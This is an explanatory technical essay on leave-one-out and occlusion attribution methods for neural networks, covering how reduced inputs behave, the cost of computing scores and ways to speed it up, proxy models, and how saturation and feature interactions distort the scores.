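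Feng and colleagues reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". Given a paragraph that contained the answer, the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the procedure left 2.3 words of a question, whether it was about a paragraph or an image, and 1.5 words of a sentence in the task of comparing two sentences.

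People could not do the same. When the questions were reduced, their score for matching the correct answer fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100 on questions about paragraphs, and their accuracy fell from 76% to 41% on questions about images. When asked to choose between a reduced input and one of the same length with words removed at random, they chose each about equally often in most tasks.

The problem can appear at the first removal. In one example, a paragraph about the Super Bowl said where the Panthers and the Broncos had practised. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the procedure removed "Broncos" first, as the least important word. The question no longer identified the team, but the model remained confident in the correct answer.

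Feng and colleagues blame the model for this, not the method, and I agree. The model didn't need the word "Broncos", and a low leave-one-out score correctly reflects that. But leave-one-out removes only one word at a time, so it can miss the same fault if the fault appears only after several words are removed.

Further training to make the models uncertain about reduced inputs partly corrected the problem. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, and the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, which is still short.

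### Masking in current language models

The models in these experiments are small and old by present standards, and the exact figures may not hold for current ones. But the question of what to replace a removed feature with is still open. Liaw and colleagues (2026) define the leave-one-out score by deleting the token from the prompt, but in practice they use gradual attention masking.

Their estimates are guaranteed to be accurate only if the output responds smoothly enough to partial removal. They warn that some ways of partially removing a feature won't meet this condition. Attention masking appeared to meet it in their tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. So the choice of replacement can affect both what a score means and how accurately an analyst can estimate it.

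### The size of the patch

In an image, the analyst also has to decide how much to remove at a time. Ancona and colleagues explain one photograph several times, using grey squares of a different size each time. The maps differ greatly, and only the larger squares produce a map that concentrates on the main subject.

One reason to hide a square of pixels rather than a single pixel is that one pixel seldom matters, since its neighbours show nearly the same thing. In an image 224 pixels wide and high, a square of 16 by 16 pixels covers 0.5% of the area, and a square of 56 by 56 covers 6.25%, enough to hide a whole face. Hiding a large square can show that the network relies on the face, but not whether it relies on the eyes or the mouth. The analyst also can't get the large square's score by adding up the scores of the small squares inside it, unless the model is linear.

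A map that picks out the main subject may also look more accurate than it is, because it matches what people expect. A network can rely on the background, in which case a more scattered map could be more accurate. Larger patches do not remove the problem of strange inputs either. Jain and colleagues found the ResNet's bias with squares of every size from 14 to 56 pixels, although it was weaker with very large ones.

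Sometimes the object in the image suggests a better shape to remove than a square. In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021) studied networks that search telescope images for gravitational lenses, in which the mass of one galaxy bends the light of another behind it into arcs or a ring. A single pixel has a negligible effect on these networks, so the team set whole rings of pixels to zero, centred on the nearer galaxy, and varied the radius.

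Accuracy on simulated lenses fell most, to about 75%, when the ring began 1.3 arcseconds (about five pixels) from the centre, where the bent light usually appears. This is hard to explain by the strangeness of the blacked-out images alone, because a wider ring blacks out more pixels but had less effect. On galaxies that were not lenses, the rings made no difference at any radius. This is weaker evidence, because the same would have happened if black rings simply pushed the network towards answering "not a lens".

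## Computational cost on large inputs

Leave-one-out takes one forward pass on the full input and one more for each feature, so n features need n + 1 passes. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the total depends on what the analyst removes at each step.

| What the analyst removes | Removals | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 224 × 224 = 50,176 | 50,177 |
| Squares of 16 by 16 pixels, side by side | 14 × 14 = 196 | 197 |
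| The same squares, moved 8 pixels at a time | 27 × 27 = 729 | 730 |

The squares in the last row overlap. Their left edges fall at pixels 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 208, which makes 27 positions across and 27 down. Overlap gives a finer map, but halving the step roughly quadruples the number of passes, to 2,810 for steps of 4 pixels.

*Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* notes that in-silico mutagenesis needs 3L passes for a DNA sequence of L letters. Each letter has three alternatives, so Basset's 600-letter input takes 1,800 passes and AlphaGenome's million-letter input takes 3 million.

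The passes are independent, so an analyst with a hundred processors can run a hundred at a time. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations* (Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou, 2019) cites a case in which explaining one image took 500,000 passes and an hour on a GPU.

Gradient methods avoid this growth because backpropagation computes the gradient for every feature in a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues note that some methods need several backward passes, but that the number doesn't depend on how many features there are. A method that averages 50 gradients needs 50 backward passes whether the input has ten features or fifty thousand.

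Perturbation methods can need fewer passes than gradient methods when a model has many outputs. Schreiber, Nair and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accelerating in-silico saturation mutagenesis using compressed sensing* that a gradient method generally needs a backward pass for each output, whereas a forward pass returns all the outputs together. For Basset, 1,801 forward passes are enough to explain the predictions for all 164 cell types, while averaging 50 gradients for each cell type would take 8,200 backward passes. Leave-one-out also takes much less computation than exact Shapley values, which can require the output for all 2ⁿ selections of features.

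### The cost for a language model

For a language model, total compute depends on the number of tokens in each pass as well as the number of passes, so Liu and colleagues count arithmetic operations. They use a common rule of thumb that a model with P parameters performs about 2P operations per input token, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

Suppose the context contains |C| sources of T tokens each. Removing one source leaves T(|C| − 1) tokens to read, and the analyst does this |C| times. The total is

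2PT|C|(|C| − 1)

For a model with 70 billion parameters and a context of 1,000 sentences of 25 tokens each, scoring every sentence takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is roughly 1,000 times the 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations needed for one pass over the same 25,000 tokens.

The formula omits the question and the response, which are usually short. It also omits the first pass on the full context, because the probability of the response can be recorded during generation.

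A more serious omission from the formula is the computation that attention layers do on pairs of tokens, since each token draws on the tokens before it. The number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so the formula underestimates the total computation, especially for long prompts. Even without this omitted work, doubling the number of sentences roughly quadruples the total, because there are twice as many passes and each processes twice as much text. The computation on pairs would grow about eightfold.

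### Reusing results that a removal can't change

Much of this computation is repeated. Most language models process text from left to right, so what a model computes for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In each attention layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value is the information that is weighted. If the analyst removes sentence 400, the keys and values of the first 399 sentences don't change.

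The analyst can therefore store all the keys and values during the first pass and start each later pass where the sentence was removed. With 1,000 sentences, the number to recompute ranges from 999 when the first is removed to none when the last is removed. On average, each pass recomputes half of the context, which halves the total to PT|C|(|C| − 1). The scores are the same apart from rounding errors. In practice, Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times.

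Convolutional networks allow computation to be reused between occlusions because each filter reads only a small window of the layer below. Covering one part of an image therefore affects only nearby values in the early layers. Nakandala and colleagues built Krypton, a program that stores the output of every layer for the original image. For each position of the occluding patch, it recomputes only the block of values that the patch can affect and takes the rest from storage.

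The size of this block depends on the filter width. If a filter k positions wide moves one position at a time, a changed block w positions wide changes w + k − 1 positions in the next layer. With filters 3 pixels wide, a 16-pixel patch affects a block 18 pixels wide after one layer and 20 after two. Other layers shrink the image, and the block covers a growing share of it. Eventually the block fills the layer, and nothing from that point on can be reused.

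Nakandala and colleagues calculated that working this way could make most of the well-known networks they examined only two to three times faster on images of 224 by 224 pixels. The best case was VGG16, which has small filters. With 16-pixel patches moved 4 pixels at a time, Krypton produced exact heatmaps 5.4 times faster on a CPU and 3.9 times faster on a GPU. For Inception3, which has many branches, the GPU version ran at 0.7 times the speed of the plain method. A GPU is fastest on large, regular batches, and cutting out and pasting many small blocks can take more time than it saves.

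In genomics, fastISM applies the same idea to in-silico mutagenesis. Its documentation gives an example with a network similar to Basset and a 1,000-letter sequence in which a single letter in the middle changes.

| Stage of the network | Positions affected |
|---|---|
| First convolution, with filters 19 letters wide | 19 of 1,000 |
| First pooling layer | 7 of 333 |
| Second pooling layer | 5 of 83 |
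| Fully connected layers | All |

A pooling layer summarises neighbouring positions, for example by keeping only the largest value. The fully connected layers combine values from the whole sequence, so fastISM has to recompute them completely, but most of the computation is in the convolutions.

According to Schreiber and colleagues, fastISM can run up to about ten times faster than the plain method, but only on large batches of sequences. It is usually slower on small batches, which researchers use when exploring a few sequences at a time.

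Their own program, Yuzu, runs each convolution over the full length of the sequence but needs far fewer of them. At each layer, it works with the differences between the values for each changed sequence and those for the original, which are zero at most positions. Yuzu adds the differences from many changed sequences together in random combinations, runs the convolution on the combinations and then works out the result for each sequence. This is possible because most of the differences are zero, just as laboratories can save tests by pooling samples from several patients when few of them are ill.

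The separation is exact because convolution is linear, so convolving a sum gives the sum of the separate convolutions. Knowing in advance which positions can differ from zero also helps. Yuzu has to separate the sequences again before each nonlinear step. The number of combinations depends on how far a change can spread, not on sequence length, so the number of passes through the convolutions stays constant as sequences get longer. Schreiber and colleagues measured speedups of more than ten times on several common designs.

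Vision transformers allow much less computation to be reused. In their attention layers, the values for each patch can depend on every other patch, so removing one patch changes the values for all the others almost immediately.

### Searching coarsely first

Reusing computation leaves the scores unchanged but saves only a limited amount of compute. Saving more requires approximating the scores, for example by skipping features that look unimportant.

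Liu and colleagues reduce the cost by scoring paragraphs before sentences. In their example, the algorithm removes each of a document's ten paragraphs in turn and keeps the two with the highest scores. It then joins these two into a shorter context and removes their sentences one at a time.

In the 1,000-sentence example, suppose each paragraph has ten sentences and the analyst keeps the best five of the 100 paragraphs. The first stage takes 100 passes, each over 990 sentences, and the second takes 50 passes, each over 49 sentences. The model processes 101,450 sentences instead of 999,000, a nearly tenfold reduction. As the context grows, the reduction factor approaches the number of sentences in a paragraph, as long as the number of paragraphs kept stays fixed.

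The method assumes that a paragraph's score is roughly the sum of its sentences' scores, which is exactly true in a linear model. Liu and colleagues tested the assumption with Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia pages, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two quantities. A correlation this high shows that the ranking of paragraphs is usually reliable, but not that the two quantities are equal. It would be just as high if every paragraph's score were half the sum of its sentences' scores.

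The assumption fails when sentences in a paragraph repeat or depend on one another, or when they have opposing effects that don't simply add up. Even when the scores do add up, the algorithm can make a different error. If one sentence in a paragraph scores 2 and another scores −2, the paragraph scores about zero, so the algorithm discards it, including the sentence that strongly supported the response.

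The second-stage score measures how necessary a sentence is within the shortened context, which may differ from how necessary it was in the original. For example, a sentence may look more important once the algorithm has discarded a paragraph that could have replaced it.

Krypton offers a similar search for images. It first moves the patch in large steps to find the areas where the probability falls most, then searches those areas again in small steps. If the steps are 16 pixels and then 4, and the second stage covers a quarter of the map, the search takes 3.2 times fewer passes than using 4-pixel steps over the whole map. The first stage can miss an important area that is smaller than the patch.

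Krypton can also limit the affected block to a set share of a layer. Values at the edge of the block usually depend on the patch through only a few connections, so ignoring these values tends to cause small errors. With both approximations, Krypton was up to 34.5 times faster than the plain method on a CPU and up to 16 times faster on a GPU for VGG16 on retinal scans. The diseased area in these scans is usually small, and Nakandala and colleagues chose to examine only a tenth of the map closely. The gains were smaller on chest X-rays and everyday photographs.

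To control the errors from limiting the block, they set a target of 0.9 for the similarity between the approximate and exact heatmaps, where 1 means identical. This is a reasonable standard for a map's overall appearance, but a map that meets it can still lack a small spot, which might be what a radiologist is looking for.

### Using a smaller model

Another approximation replaces the model itself. Liu and colleagues calculate leave-one-out scores for a large model's response using a smaller model from the same family, which they call a proxy. The proxy only has to assign a probability to the response, not be able to generate it.

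Using a smaller proxy model reduces computation in proportion to its size, so replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one reduces it by a factor of 8.75. On HotpotQA, scores from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. The correlation was still 0.88 with a 1-billion-parameter proxy. Proxies from a different model family did somewhat worse.

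These are averages over many sources, and a small proxy model could give misleading scores for a particular source. For example, the large model may have learned a fact in training that the small model can only get from the prompt. A document containing that fact would then score high with the small model even though it made little difference to the large one.

Pruning reduces this risk by using the proxy only to choose candidates. The proxy scores every source, the analyst keeps the highest-scoring ones, and the large model rescores them in a shortened context. However, if the proxy ranks an important source too low, the large model never scores it. In one test on HotpotQA, where contexts average about 41 sentences, keeping the proxy's top ten preserved 85% of the large model's most important sources.

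The next table applies the formulas to the 1,000-sentence example, assuming that pruning keeps 50 sentences. The unit is one pass of the 70-billion-parameter model over the whole context.

| Method | Cost in full passes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 999 | 1 |
| Stored keys and values | 500 | 2 |
| Paragraphs first | 101 | 9.8 |
| 8-billion-parameter proxy | 114 | 8.75 |
| Proxy, then pruning | 117 | 8.6 |

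Storing keys and values, scoring paragraphs first and using the 8-billion-parameter proxy throughout would together reduce the computation to about six full passes.

### How accurate the fast scores are

Liu and colleagues combined methods to make attribution more than 300 times faster. At that speed, attributing a response took about a thirtieth of the time the large model took to generate it.

To measure accuracy, they first calculated exact leave-one-out scores with the large model and used a statistical outlier test to find the sources with unusually high scores. They then ranked all the sources by their approximate scores and used average precision to measure how close to the top these outliers came. Average precision is 1 when all the outliers rank above all the other sources. If a context has two outliers and the fast method ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the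 first outlier and 2/4 at the second, so the average is 0.75.

This test is sensible for someone who wants to find the few sources that mattered, but it doesn't measure whether the scores themselves are accurate, and it doesn't cover sources with negative scores. On this test, the fast methods were as accurate as ContextCite and used a small fraction of the computation. ContextCite removes random groups of sources and fits a linear formula to the outputs. Its weights therefore reflect runs in which many sources are missing, which puts it at some disadvantage here because the test treated exact leave-one-out scores as the correct answer.

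Liu and colleagues also compared the rankings with sentences that people had marked as important in HotpotQA. At a 300-fold speedup, average precision fell by only about 10%.

The contexts in these tests were fairly short, averaging 38 to 50 sources and about 1,200 to 4,100 tokens. The team left out or shortened the longest documents because they needed exact scores for comparison. It is therefore uncertain how well the approximations work with 1,000 sentences, where they would be most useful.

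### Estimating removals from gradients

A gradient covers every feature at once, so it can also predict the effect of removing features without running the model on each removal. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) computes one gradient for a video, multiplies it by the change that a patch would make to each value it covers, and adds up the results. The same gradient works for every position of the patch. Averaging over many replacements for the covered region also takes little extra computation, because the gradient removes the need for a separate forward pass for each replacement.

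A patch that covers a small area can still change the pixels inside it a great deal, which undermines the justification that a small patch changes the input only slightly. The prediction failed badly for the bank's capped savings score, where the gradient was zero but removing the savings lowered the score by 12 points.

Averaging the gradient at several points between the original input and a reference input can help it approximate occlusion scores. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential* does this for DNA, using points between the actual sequence and one made of a single repeated letter. How closely the result matched in-silico mutagenesis depended on the model's complexity.

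Neither method guarantees a limit on its error. Liaw and colleagues provide such a guarantee, assuming the model is what they call stable. Each token can be masked gradually, on a scale from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully masked). In the Taylor series for the output as a function of these masking levels, the gradient supplies only the linear term, and the higher-order terms are much harder to compute. For 25,000 tokens, the quadratic term alone has 625 million coefficients.

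Liaw and colleagues estimate these coefficients together. They choose a random number for each dial, turn all the dials at once in those proportions and calculate how the gradient changes, a result they call a sketch. For any one token, the sketch mixes the token's own effect with its interactions with all the others. To estimate the token's own effect, they multiply each sketch by the random number used for that token and average over many sketches. The interactions tend to cancel because they are as likely to come out positive as negative.

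The toy function x1 × x2 shows the cancellation. With dials w1 and w2, the output is

(1 − w1)(1 − w2) = 1 − w1 − w2 + w1w2

Removing x1 sets w1 to 1 and leaves w2 at 0, so the last term contributes nothing, and the gradient alone gives the correct leave-one-out score of 1. Suppose each random number is either +1 or −1. A single sketch then estimates the contribution of the last term as either +1/2 or −1/2, and the average over many sketches approaches the correct value, zero. (The actual algorithm uses random complex numbers, which also work for the cubic and higher terms.)

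Interactions therefore add noise to this method's estimates, and stability limits that noise. A model is stable if the terms of its Taylor series shrink quickly enough from one order to the next. The size of each term is measured over all tokens together, and the limit must not grow with the length of the prompt. The highest-order terms are then small enough to ignore, and only a limited number of tokens can have strong interactions, however long the prompt is. The algorithm uses the sketches to find the tokens with the noisiest estimates, then removes those tokens individually to get exact values.

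For an error proportional to ε, the number of calls to the model grows in proportion to

√log(1/ε) / ε

The number of tokens does not appear in this expression, so in principle a prompt of a million tokens needs no more calls than one of a hundred thousand.

However, the constants in the proof give about 19,500 calls for ε = 1/16 and a 1% chance of failure, so the guarantee offers no savings on prompts with fewer tokens than that. Constants in proofs are often much larger than practice requires, but each sketch also takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass because it involves derivatives of the gradient.

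Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm of the same kind can do substantially better. Their proof uses purely quadratic functions with random coefficients. The leave-one-out values are then the diagonal entries of a coefficient matrix, and each call reveals only a few combinations of the matrix's entries. After too few calls, many diagonal entries are still uncertain, and at least one estimate is likely to be wrong by more than the allowed error. This limit applies to algorithms that use only the model's outputs and derivatives. An algorithm that also uses the model's internal structure, for example by storing keys and values, might need less computation.

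Their experiment was much smaller than the theory might suggest. They gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short passages and asked what colour a coating turns when heated. Only the seventh passage contained the answer. They removed whole passages rather than single tokens. They used the gradient to identify the seventh passage as the most important and calculated its score exactly. They applied the sketches to the other eleven passages while keeping the seventh in the prompt.

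Over the four orders that Liaw and colleagues examined, the terms of the Taylor series became smaller, as stability requires. The sketches also varied less from trial to trial than those of an earlier method with the same number of sketches. But both results are for the eleven less important passages, with the answer always available to the model. They describe the experiment as a "proof of concept" and note that with only twelve passages, removing each one in turn may be faster.

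## Saturation and interactions between features

Even an exact leave-one-out score can misrepresent a feature's contribution to an output. For example, two toy functions can both output 0 when neither input is present and 1 when both are, yet have very different leave-one-out scores.

| Inputs present | min(1, x1 + x2) | x1 × x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 0 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0 |
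| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Leave-one-out score of each input** | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| **Sum of the two scores** | 0 | 2 |

The scores miss the whole rise in the output for min(1, x1 + x2) and count it twice for x1 × x2.

The first function comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses it to argue that removal-based methods can underestimate important features. The network has one hidden unit, which subtracts both inputs from 1 and sets any negative result to 0. The output is 1 minus the hidden unit's value. When both inputs are 0, the hidden unit is 1 and the output is 0. Changing one input to 1 lowers the hidden unit to 0 and raises the output to 1. Changing the second input to 1 as well would take the hidden unit to −1, but negative values are set to 0, so the output stays at 1. The output is then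 saturated, meaning that it no longer responds to further evidence.

### Interaction terms

A single identity explains both results. It splits the output into terms, one for each set of features. The term for a single feature is what that feature adds to the baseline output by itself:

d(1) = v(x1 alone) − v(∅)

The term for a pair is whatever the single terms leave unexplained:

d(1, 2) = v(x1 and x2) − v(∅) − d(1) − d(2)

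The term for three features is the output with only those three present, minus the baseline output, the three single terms and the three pair terms. Terms for larger sets follow the same pattern. The output for any selection of features is then v(∅) plus the terms for all the sets inside that selection. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, and Gevaert and Saeys note that this decomposition is unique.

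Removing feature i eliminates every term whose set contains i and leaves the others unchanged. Therefore

score of feature i = the sum of d(S) over all sets S that contain i

| Set of features | Term for min(1, x1 + x2) | Term for x1 × x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | −1 | 1 |
| **Score of x1** | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

In the first function, each input adds 1 by itself, but together they add 1 rather than 2, so the interaction term is −1. Each input's score includes the whole interaction term, so both scores are 0. In the second function, the interaction term is the only nonzero term, and both scores include all of it.

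The sum of the scores counts each term once for every feature in its set, so pair terms count twice and three-way terms three times. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves the identity for occlusion and gives an example with three features. A classifier's score for "study room" is 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each input is 1 if the object is in the picture. With all three objects present, the output is 5. The leave-one-out scores are 5 for the book, 2 for the desk and 2 for the lamp, which add up to 9 because the three-way term of 2 is counted three times.

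Leave-one-out scores can sum to the model's output even when features interact. For the function x1 × x2 + min(1, x3 + x4), with all four inputs at 1, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. They sum to the output, 2, only because the product's contribution is counted twice, which offsets the omission of the minimum's contribution.

### How a score reaches zero

A negative interaction term often means that two features overlap. *ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system that recommends AI models for a task, reports that two of the system's inputs, each model's name and its written description, were useful alone but added less when combined. Removing one at a time obscured this overlap. These scores measure performance over a dataset rather than the output for a single case, but the arithmetic is the same.

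*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) shows the effect in a network that reads text one letter at a time. Hao set the weights by hand, so the correct explanation was known in advance. The network detects certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. In "acb", removing either the "a" or the "b" destroys the pair, so both get positive scores. In "aacb", either "a" can form the pair, so occlusion gives both a score of zero, the same as the irrelevant "c".

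If we count a detected pair as an output of 1, the terms for "aacb" are 1 for the first "a" with the "b", 1 for the second "a" with the "b", and −1 for both "a"s with the "b". Each "a" scores 1 − 1 = 0, while the "b" scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The two "a"s have no pair term because neither has any effect without the "b", so their overlap appears only in the term that includes all three.

A feature can also score zero because another feature cancels its effect. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical model in which a normal temperature lowers a patient's predicted risk of death, unless the patient has recently taken a drug that reduces fever. Suppose a normal reading lowers the risk score by 2, and the drug cancels this reduction but has no other effect. The reading's own term is −2 and its interaction with the drug is +2, so the reading scores 0 and the drug scores 2.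 The reading scores 0 because the drug has made it uninformative, not because another feature duplicates it.

A leave-one-out score of zero does not distinguish a feature with no terms from one with several terms that cancel.

Removing features in groups changes how often the method counts a term. Deng and colleagues show that a patch's score includes each term once if the term involves at least one feature in the patch. A patch covering both inputs of either toy function therefore scores 1, which equals the rise in the output. But the analyst has to know which features to group, and the patch's score doesn't show how they interact. Occlusion usually assigns the patch's score to every pixel inside it, so a pixel can get credit for an interaction that involves only its neighbours.

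### Flat gradients and flat removals

Saturation also affects gradients, but in a different way. Sarpong and Commey define saturation as a gradient near zero around the actual input, even though the output responds to the feature over a wider range. The bank's capped savings score met this definition, but leave-one-out still gave a useful answer for it.

The toy function min(1, x1 + x2) shows how one problem turns into the other as the inputs grow.

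| Input (x1, x2) | Output | Gradient for x1 | Leave-one-out score of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At (0.6, 0.6), the sum exceeds the cap and the gradient is zero, but removing x1 lowers the output to 0.6. At (1, 1), x2 alone keeps the output at the cap as x1 falls from 1 to 0.

A feature's leave-one-out score is zero only if the output's slope with respect to that feature averages zero between the feature's actual value and its baseline. If increasing the feature never lowers the output, the slope must be zero at almost every point in between. The gradient is zero whenever the slope is zero at the actual input, which is a much weaker condition, so leave-one-out scores are less prone to saturation than gradients.

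Another of Hao's networks reads a string of brackets and predicts which closing bracket should come next. Its internal values lie so far along the flat part of a curve that all three gradient-based methods in the study gave every bracket a score of zero. Occlusion doesn't rely on gradients, and it sometimes produced nonzero scores because removing a whole bracket could still change the prediction. However, it didn't reliably identify the bracket that mattered.

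It is less clear how often saturation occurs in trained networks. Shrikumar and colleagues found that averaging gradients along a path worked about as well as using a single gradient on handwritten digits, which they took as a sign that saturation is uncommon in that task. This evidence is indirect and concerns gradients rather than removals.

Sarpong and Commey recommend averaging the gradient along a path to reduce saturation. The choice of path matters because moving x1 alone gives the leave-one-out score again, which is still zero for min(1, x1 + x2). Integrated Gradients moves all the features together and gives a different result.

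### Saturation at the output

Some saturation comes only from the analyst's choice of output. Classifiers usually compute an unbounded score and then convert it into a probability, p. With two classes, the unbounded score is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). When the log-odds are high, even a large change in them hardly affects the probability.

Suppose the log-odds are 10 and a feature contributes 4 of that. Removing it lowers the log-odds to 6 and the probability from 0.99995 to 0.9975, so its leave-one-out score is only 0.0024. The next table compares this with the same drop of 4 from two lower starting log-odds.

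| Log-odds before and after | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 4 |
| 2 to −2 | 0.76 | 2.00 | 4 |
| −6 to −10 | 0.0024 | 4.00 | 4 |

Log-probability hides the loss in the first row as much as probability does, because the logarithm of a number close to 1 is close to 0. It shows the loss much better when the probability is low. Log-odds give the same score in every row.

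The hidden loss can matter in practice. In the first row, the chance of the other class rises from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 400, a large difference for someone concerned with rare errors.

Converting log-odds to probability can also create interactions between features whose effects add up inside the model. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) consider two inputs that each add 100 to log-odds that start at 0. In log-odds, both leave-one-out scores are 100 and there is no interaction. In probability, the baseline output is 0.5 and either input alone raises it almost to 1. The individual effects are then about 0.5 each and the interaction is about −0.5, so both leave-one-out scores are practically zero. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the score before the conversion.

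With more than two classes, the model computes an unbounded score, called a logit, for each class. An analyst who looks at only one logit can make the opposite mistake of crediting a feature that doesn't affect the probabilities. Lee and colleagues include a test in which some features add the same amount to every logit. Removing one of these features would lower the logit of the class being explained but leave the probabilities unchanged. The log-odds of that class against all the others don't have this problem, because a constant added to every logit cancels out.

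Log-probability, the usual output in context attribution, works well for combining evidence when the response is improbable. Suppose a response has probability 0.002 with neither of two documents, 0.02 with only one and 0.2 with both. In log-probability, each document scores about 2.3 and there is no interaction. In probability, each scores 0.18, so the scores sum to 0.36, but adding both documents raises the probability by only 0.198.

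Short answers that the model is almost certain of are a bigger problem, as are near-certain tokens within a long response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a token whose log-odds fall from 10 to 6 lowers the total by only 0.0024. The analyst has to calculate each token's log-odds separately to detect this drop. This requires no extra forward passes, but software may round a probability to exactly 1, which makes the log-odds infinite unless the analyst calculates them from the logits.

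Checking only whether the answer is still correct hides even more. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removes components from inside the language model GPT-2 on a task that requires choosing between two names. Each component responds to a particular name. On prompts where that name was the answer, removing one component reduced the answer's lead over the other name by an average of 0.67 logits. Yet with fifteen components removed at once, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts.

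The paper attributes this to redundant pathways in the network, but some of it may have a simpler explanation. Most of the fifteen components respond to names that aren't the answer to a given prompt, so removing them should have little effect on that prompt. An answer that scores well above the alternatives can also lose some of its margin and still rank first.

Log-odds are therefore a better default for finding the evidence a model used. Probability is better for measuring how much a removal changes the chance of a particular output. Neither choice helps with saturation inside the network. If min(1, x1 + x2) were the log-odds, both scores would still be zero.

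### A controlled test of saturation

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, built images in which either of two patches was enough to produce the network's output. They started with an image of random noise and a network trained on ImageNet, whose weights they kept fixed. They then optimised the pixels of the two patches until the network's score for a chosen class was the same with either patch alone as with both. They moved the patches during optimisation so that the result wouldn't depend on their position.

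The team argued that a good explanation should credit both patches equally. For each method, they added up the attribution inside each patch and correlated the two totals across images. They also measured how much credit each method gave to a patch that had no effect on the output.

| Method | Correlation between the two sufficient patches (higher is better) | Credit to a patch with no effect (lower is better) |
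|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.221 | 1.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| FullGrad | −0.130 | 1.00 |
| IBA | −0.223 | 0.211 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.571 | 0.452 |
| Extremal Perturbation | −0.680 | 0.047 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, so it tends to keep one patch and ignore the other. IBA, which also searches for a region sufficient for the prediction, showed the same tendency. Most of the other methods highlighted both patches in the published examples, but Khakzar and colleagues warn that some may do so because they highlight almost everything. Guided Backpropagation had the highest correlation but also assigned a lot of attribution to the irrelevant patch. Grad-CAM, which uses activations and gradients from a late layer, is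 the only method in the table with a positive correlation and little attribution to the irrelevant patch.

Correlation is also an imperfect measure of equal credit. A method that always gave one patch twice as much credit as the other would have a correlation of 1. If the total credit were the same for every image, a method that gave each patch a share varying only between 49% and 51% would have a correlation of −1.

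Khakzar and colleagues did not test plain occlusion, but their construction largely determines the scores it would give. The optimisation penalised any change in the class score when noise replaced either patch and the other stayed in place. That change is the patch's leave-one-out score with noise as the baseline, so where the optimisation succeeded, occlusion with the same baseline must give both patches a score close to zero.

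### Is zero the right answer?

A defender of leave-one-out can reply that zero is correct, because the score measures necessity and neither patch is necessary. Khakzar and colleagues treat equal credit as a desirable property, but a measure of necessity need not satisfy it.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) gives this reply some mathematical support. The interaction terms above describe changes from an input in which every feature is at baseline. The paper instead measures changes from the actual input with only feature i removed, so the leave-one-out score contains only the effect of feature i and no interaction terms. The double-counting and the cancelled credit disappear because they came from starting at the all-baseline input, which leave-one-out does not do.

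Leave-one-out works well when a single feature is necessary. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. In the version that responded most reliably, leave-one-out assigned all of its attribution to the trigger, while a method that estimates Shapley values assigned it 67% and Integrated Gradients assigned it 4%. This was an easy case because no other word could trigger the response. In a less reliable version of the model, even leave-one-out assigned only 8% to the trigger.

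The toy function min(1, x1 + x2) is a harder test of the defence. At the input (1, 1), each feature scores zero, which correctly predicts that the output will stay at 1 if that feature alone is missing. But if both are missing, the output falls to 0, while the two scores add up to a predicted fall of zero. The score of x1 compares (1, 1) with (0, 1), and the score of x2 compares (1, 1) with (1, 0), so neither involves the output at (0, 0).

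Leave-one-out scores are also hard to compare across inputs, because a feature's score can change when only another feature changes. At (1, 0), x1 has a score of 1. At (1, 1), its score is 0, although x1 and the output are both still 1. If an analyst averages these scores over many inputs to find out which features a model uses, a feature will look least important on the inputs where other evidence supports the same output.

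Leave-one-out and occlusion scores are useful for finding out whether removing one particular feature would change the output. They are unreliable for dividing credit among features, predicting the effect of removing several features, or deciding that the model ignored a feature.

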